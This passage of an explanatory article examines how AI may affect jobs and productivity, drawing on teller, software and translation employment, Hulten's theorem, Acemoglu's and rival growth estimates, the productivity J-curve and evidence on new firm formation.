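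Banks had other reasons to open more branches besides lower costs. Oks quotes David Autor's observation that deregulation also encouraged them to expand. Banks probably opened some branches to win customers from rivals, too. The growth in branches therefore overstates how much customers responded to lower costs.

The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000 (Richmond Fed, 2025). Teller jobs fell too, though estimates differ. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30%, while Oks's figures show the number of full-time tellers falling by half, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025, including part-time ones, and projects that the number will fall another 13% by 2035.

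Oks attributes the decline mainly to the smartphone. Cash machines were already everywhere by 2010 and had made branches cheaper to run. Mobile banking gave customers a reason not to visit a branch at all. In the formula, cash machines lowered the price of branch banking, whereas phones reduced how much of it people wanted at any price. Most closures were in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first, which fits this explanation. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects more capable cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch.

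The teller story is therefore a poor guide to whether a job is safe in the long run. Demand offset most of one technology's effect on teller jobs for a few decades, until another technology gave customers a substitute for the whole service.

### Software since ChatGPT

Software development is the best current test of the condition, because AI has made developers more productive and the occupation is large. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Employment still rose because software output, adjusted for price changes, grew even faster, at about 9.3% a year.

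Demand therefore expanded enough to keep the number of developers growing, at least until early 2026. It is less clear whether demand expanded because AI made software cheaper. Software output had already outpaced productivity for two decades, and companies might have wanted more software even at the old price, especially to build AI products. The formula requires the response of demand to price alone, which can't be determined just from output and productivity rising together. Bessen also describes the recent productivity figures as only suggestive, since they cover three years.

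The evidence from job advertisements is more mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15% after Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%. But developer advertisements were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment among young developers, so overall growth in the occupation can hide losses for people trying to enter it.

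Layoff announcements are worse evidence than either. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined prominent job cuts that companies or the press had linked to AI, and found other causes in every case. The payments company Block, for example, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks employers to declare whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms may under-report AI's role, but they may also exaggerate it to investors. Neither source covers companies that stopped hiring without laying anyone off.

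Bessen warns that software jobs could decline as textile jobs did if people stop wanting new or better programs, or if making software no longer requires human labour. He expects people to remain necessary for designing products and checking that they work. That assumption matters more to the forecast than the elasticity of demand does, and data up to early 2026 can't show how long it will hold.

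### Translation

Demand for translation does not seem to have grown enough to offset the work lost to AI. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) cites a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, in which more than a third of the translators who responded said they had lost work to generative AI, and over 40% said their income from translation had fallen. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. But the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also reports falls of 20% to 50% in demand for easily replaced skills, such as writing and translation, on online freelance platforms.

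These sources measure paid human work, not the total amount of text translated. Demand for translation may well be elastic, since a company can now translate web pages and manuals that were never worth a translator's fee. But translators gain nothing if software does all the extra translation by itself.

Where people are still involved, they often correct a machine's draft. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that some clients impose this work on translators and pay poorly for it. It also describes a dividing market in which excellent translators are in demand, lower-value work is under threat, and employment is fairly healthy in language jobs that involve technology. None of this evidence is a count of all translators, so total employment could have fallen by less than the freelance figures suggest.

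### Why equal exposure can have opposite effects

Software developers and translators both do work that is highly exposed to AI, but their recent histories differ. The ten-task job with an exposure score of 0.4 shows how this can happen. If AI halves the time the exposed tasks take, each worker saves a fifth of their time, and output per worker rises by 25%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 15% to 30% for most experiments in real workplaces.

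Suppose that an industry employs 10,000 people in this job and that the simple formula applies.

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs after AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 8,900 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 11,200 |

Customers usually buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, so reading the score as a forecast that a fifth of the jobs will go tends to exaggerate the losses. That forecast would be accurate only if the elasticity were zero, meaning that customers bought no more however far the price fell. But employment will grow only if the elasticity is above 1, even under the formula's generous assumptions.

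Indeed Hiring Lab's data show that job advertisements fell most between May 2022 and May 2026 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. In the last year of that period, however, advertisements in those occupations generally recovered the most. Many things besides AI affect hiring, but exposure scores alone can't predict whether job advertisements in an occupation will rise or fall.

### Where the spending goes

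Jobs that disappear from one industry can reappear in another. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on a product with an elasticity of 0.5. If its price halves, they buy 41% more of it but spend only $71 million, which leaves $29 million to spend on other things. Their real incomes have risen, because they can afford everything they bought before and more.

If labour is the only cost everywhere and wages are equal, that $29 million pays for exactly as many jobs in other industries as the first industry lost. With an elasticity of 1.5, by contrast, customers would spend $141 million on the cheaper product, and the additional $41 million would come out of their spending on other things. Job gains or losses in one industry can therefore overstate the effect on the whole economy.

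In practice, industries pay different shares of their income to workers. If the $29 million leaves an industry that pays workers 60% of its value added, wages there fall by $17.4 million. The same $29 million would add $23.2 million in wages in an industry with a labour share of 80%, but only $11.6 million in one with a share of 40%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting change in labour demand the composition effect. In their model, it is separate from the productivity and displacement effects within the automating industry, and all three are added together.

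One example is nineteenth-century American farming, which made up about a third of the economy. Farmers replaced manual work with horse-powered reapers and harvesters, and labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. But total demand for labour increased as economic activity and workers moved to industry, where labour's share was much higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890.

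A fall of 16 percentage points in a sector that makes up a third of the economy lowers the national labour share by about 5 points. Moving 14% of national value added from farming, with a labour share of 17%, to industry, with a share of 55%, would offset that. These figures are rough, partly because many farmers were self-employed, so their income combined wages with profit. But the gap between the two sectors is large enough to make a strong composition effect plausible.

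Acemoglu and Restrepo also attribute the rise in labour demand to new factory and clerical work, which raised the labour share within industry. Mechanisation and shifts in spending therefore explain only part of the recovery.

The composition effect has been much weaker since 1987. Economic activity moved from manufacturing to services, but the two had similar labour shares, so the move did little to raise total labour demand. The strength of AI's composition effect will depend on where people spend the savings. Spending more on home care would support many more jobs than spending the same amount on services provided almost entirely by AI.

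### Why the new jobs may go to other people

Displaced workers have a reasonable chance of finding similar work when cheaper production raises employment in their own occupation, but they may need different qualifications or have to move if the new jobs are in another industry. A shop assistant, for example, would need years of training to fill a nursing vacancy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total US employment will grow by 5.2 million over the decade, with most of the gains in healthcare and social assistance and in professional, scientific and technical services, and most of the losses in retail.

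Workers who lose their jobs may lack the skills for new ones, even in a related field. Bessen notes in *Toil and Technology* that desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers, but the new jobs required different skills. Similarly, the number of people with the title "computer programmer" has been falling for decades while the number of software developers has grown. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) concludes that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may still force workers into disruptive moves between industries.

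Bank tellers struggle to advance in their careers, the Burning Glass Institute notes. Loan officer seems a natural next job for them, since loan officers often work in the same branch and earn a median of $76,690 a year, compared with $43,030 for tellers. But loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree, while tellers need only a high school diploma.

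## From exposed tasks to economy-wide productivity

The number of new jobs in other industries depends partly on how much AI raises productivity across the economy. Most forecasts of that gain start from an exposure score. Economists take the share of work that is exposed, then estimate how much of it firms will use AI for and how much they will save. Haskel and Corrado, who call this method "task accounting", cite forecasts ranging from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year over the next decade. US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year on average since 1947, so the lowest forecast gain would be barely noticeable, while the highest would more than double the usual rate.

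### Total factor productivity and Hulten's theorem

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people find better ways to work, but also when they simply get more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in labour) − (capital share × growth in capital)

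Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 2%, and workers receive 60% of income. TFP growth is then 3 − 0.6 − 0.8, or 1.6%.

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, connects savings on single tasks to TFP. For small changes in a competitive economy:

Rise in TFP = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × percentage saving on the task)

If checking invoices costs 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, or about 0.2% more with the same resources. Firms will also rearrange their work to make more use of cheaper invoice checking, but when the saving is small, this adds very little.

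### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the US economy over ten years.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, with occupations weighted by total wages |
| Share of exposed tasks that AI can do profitably | 23% | A study of computer vision by Svanberg and co-authors |
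| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | The average result of two experiments, on customer support and on writing |
| Labour's share of costs, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | Industry data |

Multiplying the first two factors gives the share of tasks that AI affects, 19.9% × 23%, or 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the overall cost saving on each of those tasks, 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. The rise in TFP is therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

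GDP would rise more than TFP because firms would also invest. Acemoglu puts the GDP gain at 0.93% to 1.16% if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, and at up to 1.56% if investment responds as it did to earlier automation. He points out that this extra investment comes out of consumption, so it does not make people better off the way higher TFP does.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, such as those where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure, he assumes that AI saves only a quarter as much. If 73% of exposed tasks are easy, the gain falls to 0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), or 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative.

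This forecast used evidence from 2023 and early 2024. Its formula has held up better than the numbers in it. The exposure ratings and both experiments predate today's much more capable models, and the 23% comes from a different kind of AI.

Even a small gain in productivity can come with a large effect on workers. If AI took over the whole 4.6% of labour's tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1, a labour share of 60% would fall to about 57%. With GDP up by only 1.16%, the total wage bill would be about 3.5% lower, which would make this so-so automation. The calculation exaggerates the loss, however, because AI will speed up some of these tasks rather than take them over, and capital may grow by more in the long run. Acemoglu expects little effect on the wages of most groups, because exposure to AI is spread more evenly than exposure to earlier automation was, but he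 expects capital to gain relative to labour.

### Useful and harmful effects outside the estimate

Acemoglu counts two sources of productivity growth: AI taking over tasks, and AI helping people with tasks they still do. He discusses several others but leaves them out of the main estimate:

- New tasks, which in his framework include better ways of organising production. He says that they could raise productivity more significantly.
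- Improvements to tasks that machines already do, such as routine IT security. He expects these to matter little because generative AI affects different tasks from earlier software.
- Faster scientific research. He considered large effects unlikely within ten years, which is harder to assume now that AI contributes much more to research than it did in 2024.

The estimate also leaves out new products, because Hulten's theorem weights each saving by what people already spend, and they spend nothing on a product that does not exist. It uses the exposure score's fixed list of tasks and keeps the saving at 27% even as models improve.

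Adding the missing effects might not raise the estimate of how much better off people will be. Acemoglu argues that some new tasks are harmful, such as making deepfakes, designing manipulative advertising and attacking computer systems. GDP can count both attackers' income and victims' spending on defence.

Acemoglu roughly estimates how harmful new tasks could affect welfare, using a study of Instagram and TikTok by Bursztyn and colleagues. The study found that many users would pay for access while others use the apps, but would prefer that nobody used them. By his reading, each user brings in about $53 of revenue a month and causes harm equivalent to $19. If AI added 2% to GDP through activities with the same ratio, welfare would fall by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. The 2% is illustrative and social media may be a poor guide to AI, so the result is not a forecast of harm, but it shows that GDP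 growth from new tasks can be a misleading measure of their value.

### Which inputs make other estimates larger

Other economists have put different numbers into nearly the same formula. Their results were about ten times Acemoglu's in Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) and about thirty times his in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025).

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* |
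|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | Not included |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 175% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 20% |

Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel. Their exposure figure of 60% is three times his 19.9%, while their profitable share is a little over twice his and their labour saving about one and a half times his. But the 60% is their most doubtful input. It comes from a study that rated human abilities instead of tasks, and they assume it translates into a similar share of GDP. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and their other three inputs, their estimated gain would be 2.3% over the decade, or 0.23 points a year instead of 0.68.

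Aghion and Bunel's higher figure for profitability is easier to defend. The 23% is the share of exposed tasks that were profitable to automate at the costs of the time, and computing has been getting cheaper. They use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would make about half of exposed tasks profitable to automate within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, they get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

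The ten-year gain of about 20% in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* depends on a projected 175% rise in productivity, based on experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different strengths. But the formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the time for each task, a saving of 64%. Using this figure would reduce the ten-year gain to about 7%, and multiplying by Acemoglu's 23% for profitability would reduce it to less than 2%. In this formula, better models therefore produce a large gain only if firms also find it worthwhile to use them widely.

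The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* replaces the estimate of profitability with expected adoption rates and models how industries buy from one another. It forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a later projection for 65 US industries, raised the upper figure for TFP to 0.9 points, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work.

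*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's, which is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year and draws on records of how people use Claude. Larger savings per task cannot explain the whole difference. Even if AI eliminated all labour costs in the 4.6% of tasks Acemoglu counts, TFP would rise by only 2.5% over ten years, or 0.25 points a year. Anthropic must therefore be counting a much larger share of the economy's work.

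Usage records are more direct evidence than a study of computer vision, because each conversation is a task somebody thought worth trying with AI. But people choose the tasks where they expect Claude to help most, and the records do not show how much of the economy's work on those tasks involves AI. One accountant drafting a letter with Claude is weak evidence of how much time all accountants could save.

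Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast based on earlier technology booms rather than on tasks. If AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matched digital technology in the United States around 2000, it would add 0.8. This method includes the effects of reorganisation and new products, since both contributed to the earlier booms, but the result depends on which boom is chosen.

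### A temporary or lasting rise in growth

All these forecasts cover about a decade, and making tasks cheaper won't necessarily keep growth high after that. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but increased its growth rate only while people were adopting it. A technology that keeps leading to further inventions, or makes research more productive, can raise growth for much longer.

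If AI raises output per hour by 7% in total and adoption takes ten years, annual growth is about 0.7 percentage points higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate. If AI also made researchers permanently better at finding new ideas, some of the extra growth would continue. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out of their estimate and regard the omission as the main reason the estimate could be too low. They also give reasons for caution. For example, AI can propose millions of new materials, but researchers still have to test them in laboratories.

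### How weak links limit growth

A task that improves slowly can hold back the whole economy, much as a bottleneck task limits the value of one worker's output. Economists call such tasks weak links. They matter little when the savings on other tasks are small and a great deal when those savings are large. For example, if a task that makes up 10% of all costs became free, total costs would fall by only 10%, because the other tasks would not get cheaper.

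| Fall in the task's cost | Gain by Hulten's theorem | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if σ = 0.5 (tasks are complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 58% | 21% |
| 100% | 10% | No limit | 23% |

The theorem is almost exactly right for a saving of 10%, whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ, but it becomes less accurate as the saving grows. If the tasks are complements, going from a 99% saving to a free task raises the economy's potential output by only about 2%. By then, people spend so little on the task that further savings hardly matter, and output is limited by the other tasks, which made up 90% of the original costs. Weak links therefore give little reason to doubt Acemoglu's modest forecast, though they are a serious objection to forecasts of explosive growth.

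Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in 2019. They showed that bottlenecks could limit the effect of automation on growth, but growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use US data from the past 70 years to estimate how strong the limit might be.

In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by an estimated 3 percentage points or more a year. If a machine and a worker both cost $100 at the time of the switch and the machine then becomes 3% more productive each year relative to the worker, after 20 years the machine does the same work for about $55, compared with $100 for the worker. A forecast that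 counts only the saving when firms first adopt AI misses this later gain.

Jones and Tonetti find that 87% of US private-sector TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had never automated any tasks beyond those automated by 1950. Machines would still have improved, but the tasks left to people would have held output back. The exact figure deserves little weight because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, an exercise they describe as a "heroic measurement".

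In the model's projections, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines can do the last of the tasks that hold output back. In both cases, automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation.

Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, Jones and Tonetti's keeps the set of tasks fixed and treats an invention as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers, for example, once tilled by hand, then with an ox, and now use a tractor guided by satellite. Jones and Tonetti note that if all tasks are essential, adding another could lower output, because it creates another possible weak link. Their projections are therefore little help in judging whether new work will support demand for labour.

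Research also has weak links, which are steps that are hard to improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Benjamin Jones's argument that these steps will limit how much AI speeds up the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very fast while people still decide which matrix to invert. This bottleneck keeps growth forecasts from exploding only while people remain better than AI at choosing the problem, and AI could take over that step too.

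*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links, the unautomated tasks that limit growth. Even if both groups accept that limit, they can disagree about how long any such tasks will remain. Historical data can help estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, but they include no period in which machines could learn nearly every task.

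### What current US productivity data can show

US productivity growth is strong, though only slightly above its long-run average. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) put growth in output per hour at 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised that figure to 2.4% in December. It also raised the annualised rate for the third quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020, mainly because new data showed higher output.

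The one-year figure was revised by 0.3 points, more than four times the annual effect that Acemoglu forecasts and nearly half of what Aghion and Bunel forecast. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise estimated average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

That average is now 2.3%, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. The increase of 0.8 points is about what the more optimistic forecasts predict for AI. But the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, while the previous one began with a financial crisis. The current average is also only 0.1 points above the average since 1947.

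The Bureau's figures are also for labour productivity, whereas most of the forecasts are for TFP. Heavy investment in data centres can raise output per hour by giving the economy more capital, even if TFP does not change. Some benefits of AI may also take years to appear, because firms first have to spend time and money reorganising, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

Even with perfect data, it would take a long time to tell the forecasts apart. Suppose that annual productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point around its average and nothing else changes the trend. It would then take about ten years to distinguish a gain of 0.06 points a year from one of 0.68 with reasonable confidence. Much larger effects should show up sooner. An extra 3.5 points a year, the top of the range that Haskel and Corrado cite, is already hard to reconcile with growth of 2.4%, unless most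 of the gain is still to come.

It is also unclear whether AI is displacing workers. Hours worked did not change in the third quarter, while output grew at an annualised 4.9%. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. The labour share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Displacement by AI would reduce both hiring and the labour share. But weak hiring can have many causes, and profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% over the year, so higher markups could also explain part of the fall in the labour share.

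## Why job losses can appear before job creation

Slow hiring alongside fast output growth could mean that AI is displacing more work than it creates, or that job losses are appearing before job gains. An employer can stop hiring for a task as soon as software does it well enough, whereas rebuilding a workflow, finding new customers or starting a company can take years. Exposure scores don't include timing, so they can't help distinguish job gains that are delayed from gains that won't happen.

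### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners therefore built factories with many floors around the engine, as a History News Network article on the economic historian Paul David explains. David's 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", used the history of electrification to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity.

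Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the essay *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*. The share took about two more decades to pass half, and productivity gains arrived only in the early 1920s, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper.

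At first, many factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been, or used one motor to drive a group of machines. As Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, it took decades for them to arrive at what now seems obvious, a small motor on each machine. Owners could then place machines wherever suited the work, but doing so meant rearranging or rebuilding the factory, and they had little reason to abandon buildings that still worked.

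This history is good evidence that a technology's productivity effect can arrive long after the technology does. It doesn't show when jobs appeared or disappeared, or how long AI's effects will take. In *Computer And Dynamo*, an earlier version of the paper, David (1989) stressed that such transitions are contingent and depend on the path taken.

People have taken up AI at work faster than they took up computers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, November 2026) reports that 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. By the paper's count, that was seven years after the first usable product, OpenAI's GPT-2, whereas computer use at work took about 16 years to reach the same level. But an office where people use chatbots may still be organised as it was before, just as a factory could install an electric motor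 and keep its old belts.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the initial fall occurs because firms divert people and money into redesign and training, which official statistics do not count as output.

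Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning the process, and output falls to 900. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the ten have also produced a better process. The next year everyone returns to production, and the firm makes 1,150 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, but it is only 15% above where it started, and part of that is the return on the earlier investment. Statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later, according to the summary of the model in You On AI's *The Productivity J-Curve*.

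The uncounted investment can be large. Imas cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that counting the intangible investment that accompanies computer hardware and software would put total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure.

Nobody in this example loses a job, so productivity can fall without employment falling. The delay still matters for jobs, because the lower prices and extra sales that could raise demand for labour come only once the new process works. If the firm cuts staff before then, jobs are lost before any are created.

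### What happened at manufacturers that adopted AI

Some American manufacturers did make such cuts. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines two Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, with performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. Firms that used more AI were less productive at first. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers.

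The size of the early loss is very uncertain. In a direct comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. When the researchers used differences in access to AI skills to isolate the effect of adoption, the loss was about 44%. They apply that figure only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, not to digitally advanced firms that would have used it anyway.

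Early adopters that survived did better later. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. Younger businesses fared better than older ones. About half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

Imas cites this study as a sign that unmeasured investment is hiding AI's gains, but McElheran and colleagues argue that much of the early loss was real disruption rather than a gap in the statistics. This matters to workers because a firm with a real loss has more reason to cut jobs than one whose accounts merely omit an investment.

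The study is weaker evidence about the later recovery. Firms that closed drop out of the comparison, which makes the surviving adopters look better than the average adopter. The researchers also do not know when each firm started using AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they cannot date the turning point or say anything about generative AI.

More recent surveys do not show a general dip. Imas describes a study of over 12,000 European firms, surveyed between 2019 and 2024, which estimates that AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average without reducing employment in the short run. In a separate survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%. The direct evidence for the J-curve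 comes from one sector and an older kind of AI, so it may not apply everywhere.

### Old and new firms in the computer era

Esposito and Zhang argue that an economy can recover from such losses partly through firms that do not exist yet. Using US Census data, they divided employers into those that existed before 1978 and those that entered in 1978 or later, and kept each firm in its group as it aged.

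| Payroll jobs, millions | 1978 | 1983 | 1988 | 1993 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms from before 1978 | 67.7 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Firms that entered in 1978 or later | 2.6 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 33.0 | 45.7 |

By 1998 the newer firms held 42% of payroll jobs, while the older ones had lost 5.7 million jobs. Firms that entered in a given year together still had about 80% of their initial employment five years later.

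These figures show how much entry matters, but they are not evidence that computers caused the shift from old firms to new ones. Entry always adds jobs to the new firms' total, and some old firms close in any period, so some of the shift would have happened without computers. Nearly all of the older firms' net job loss had occurred by 1983, after a deep recession. New firms may also do familiar work, and may take their customers from older firms.

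To get closer to the effect of technology, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries, within the same broad sectors, by how closely 1980s automation patents matched the work of their occupations. The table shows how much employment differed in an industry with one standard deviation more exposure to these patents, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. For this comparison, they used 1977 as the cutoff between old and new firms.

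| Year | Older firms | Newer firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (standard error 1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |

The early loss at older firms is clear. The later gain at newer firms is smaller than its standard error, so the data are also compatible with no gain or a loss. When the comparison is not restricted to the same sector, employment at newer firms in the more exposed industries grew 17.6 points less by 1998, a statistically significant difference. The suggestion of a later recovery therefore depends on comparing within sectors. Such a comparison is reasonable, because manufacturing shrank relative to services for many reasons, but it leaves out jobs that automation moved from one sector to another.

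Timing is also a problem, because many of the patents, which date from 1980 to 1989, came after the job losses of 1982. Those losses may partly reflect which industries the recession hit hardest.

Both authors are affiliated with micro1, an AI company, and Esposito is also affiliated with Northeastern University. An AI company stands to benefit if people believe that job creation is only delayed. But the paper reports the imprecise results openly, and readers can use its tables to check how much the argument depends on them.

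### How gradual adoption can hide the losses

Esposito and Zhang also modelled the delay between job losses and job creation. In their model, an established firm automates a task when computing, human review and corrections together cost less than paying a person to do it. Meanwhile, entrepreneurs start projects that take time to become products, and founders do much of the early work without pay. The model counts only hired hours as demand for labour, so it excludes this unpaid work.

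AI then uses computing 50% more efficiently, and the basic effort of starting a project falls by 25%. The change in hired hours depends on how quickly the efficiency gain arrives and how quickly sales of existing products can grow.

| Efficiency gain | Sales of existing products | Largest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Expand at once | 0.07% | 4.1 |
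| Sudden | Expand over several years | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| Spread over seven years | Expand over several years | 0.23% | 6.8 |
| Spread over seven years | Never expand | 0.59% | 11.1 |

The large fall in the second row comes from a delay in extra sales of existing products rather than from slow entry. New projects also take time to develop in the first row, but hours barely change because established firms immediately use the savings to sell more. Any delay in those sales is enough to cause the large fall. After a sudden productivity gain, hours drop by 4.5% to 4.6% whether existing products expand quickly, slowly or never.

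Gradual adoption makes the fall in employment much shallower because existing products have time to expand, and new ones to arrive, while firms automate. It also makes the fall harder to see, because a loss of a quarter of a per cent over almost four years would be hidden by ordinary fluctuations in employment.

The eventual recovery depends on several assumptions. If sales can expand at once, the efficiency gain alone leaves hired hours 0.03% lower after 15 years, while easier project starts alone raise them by 0.30%. The long-run gain in paid work therefore comes from the assumption that AI makes new ventures easier to start. Another assumption is that each task AI does still needs a fifth of the human time it once took, for review and correction, so new products always bring some work for people. If getting richer leads people to choose more leisure than the main version assumes, hours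 are still about 0.5% below their starting level after 15 years, even though consumption is higher.

The model also includes only one improvement in AI, to which firms and workers then adjust. If AI keeps improving, new job losses could begin before the economy has recovered from the earlier ones.

Esposito and Zhang looked for job losses at existing establishments and job gains at new ones, using data on 72 US industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Neither was clearly larger in industries more exposed to language models. They acknowledge that they would see this result if adoption were gradual, but also if AI had no effect on payrolls. The estimates are also too imprecise to detect a small fall in employment. For an industry with one standard deviation more exposure, the estimated extra loss at existing establishments is 1.1% of 2019 employment, plus or minus about 3.6 percentage points.

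### Business formation since ChatGPT

New businesses are an earlier sign of job creation than payrolls, and more of them have appeared in industries where AI can help. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2026 study by Edoardo Marchesi and Sixun Tang, who rated how far AI can support the tasks of founding a firm in each industry. After ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by over 10% in the industries they rated higher. Jan Bena, Bo Bian and Mariassunta Giannetti found about 20% more start-ups, as well as net employment growth, in industries with higher task exposure.

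These studies are the best evidence so far against the view that AI creates nothing new, but they don't show how many jobs will follow. The new firms in the study by Bena and co-authors were smaller than usual, and AI may let founders do without staff they would once have hired. In a count of new firms, an AI-era start-up that needs two employees adds as much as a computer-era one that needed ten.

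Self-employment also grew in 2024, when the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, compared with 0.89 million net new private payroll jobs. Esposito and Zhang convert the increase into the equivalent of 1.3 million payroll jobs by dividing average business receipts by average pay. This estimate is generous because receipts include money that goes on costs, and new businesses may earn less than average. Some owners may also have started a business because they lost a job, so part of the increase may reflect displacement.

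### What happened to telephone operators

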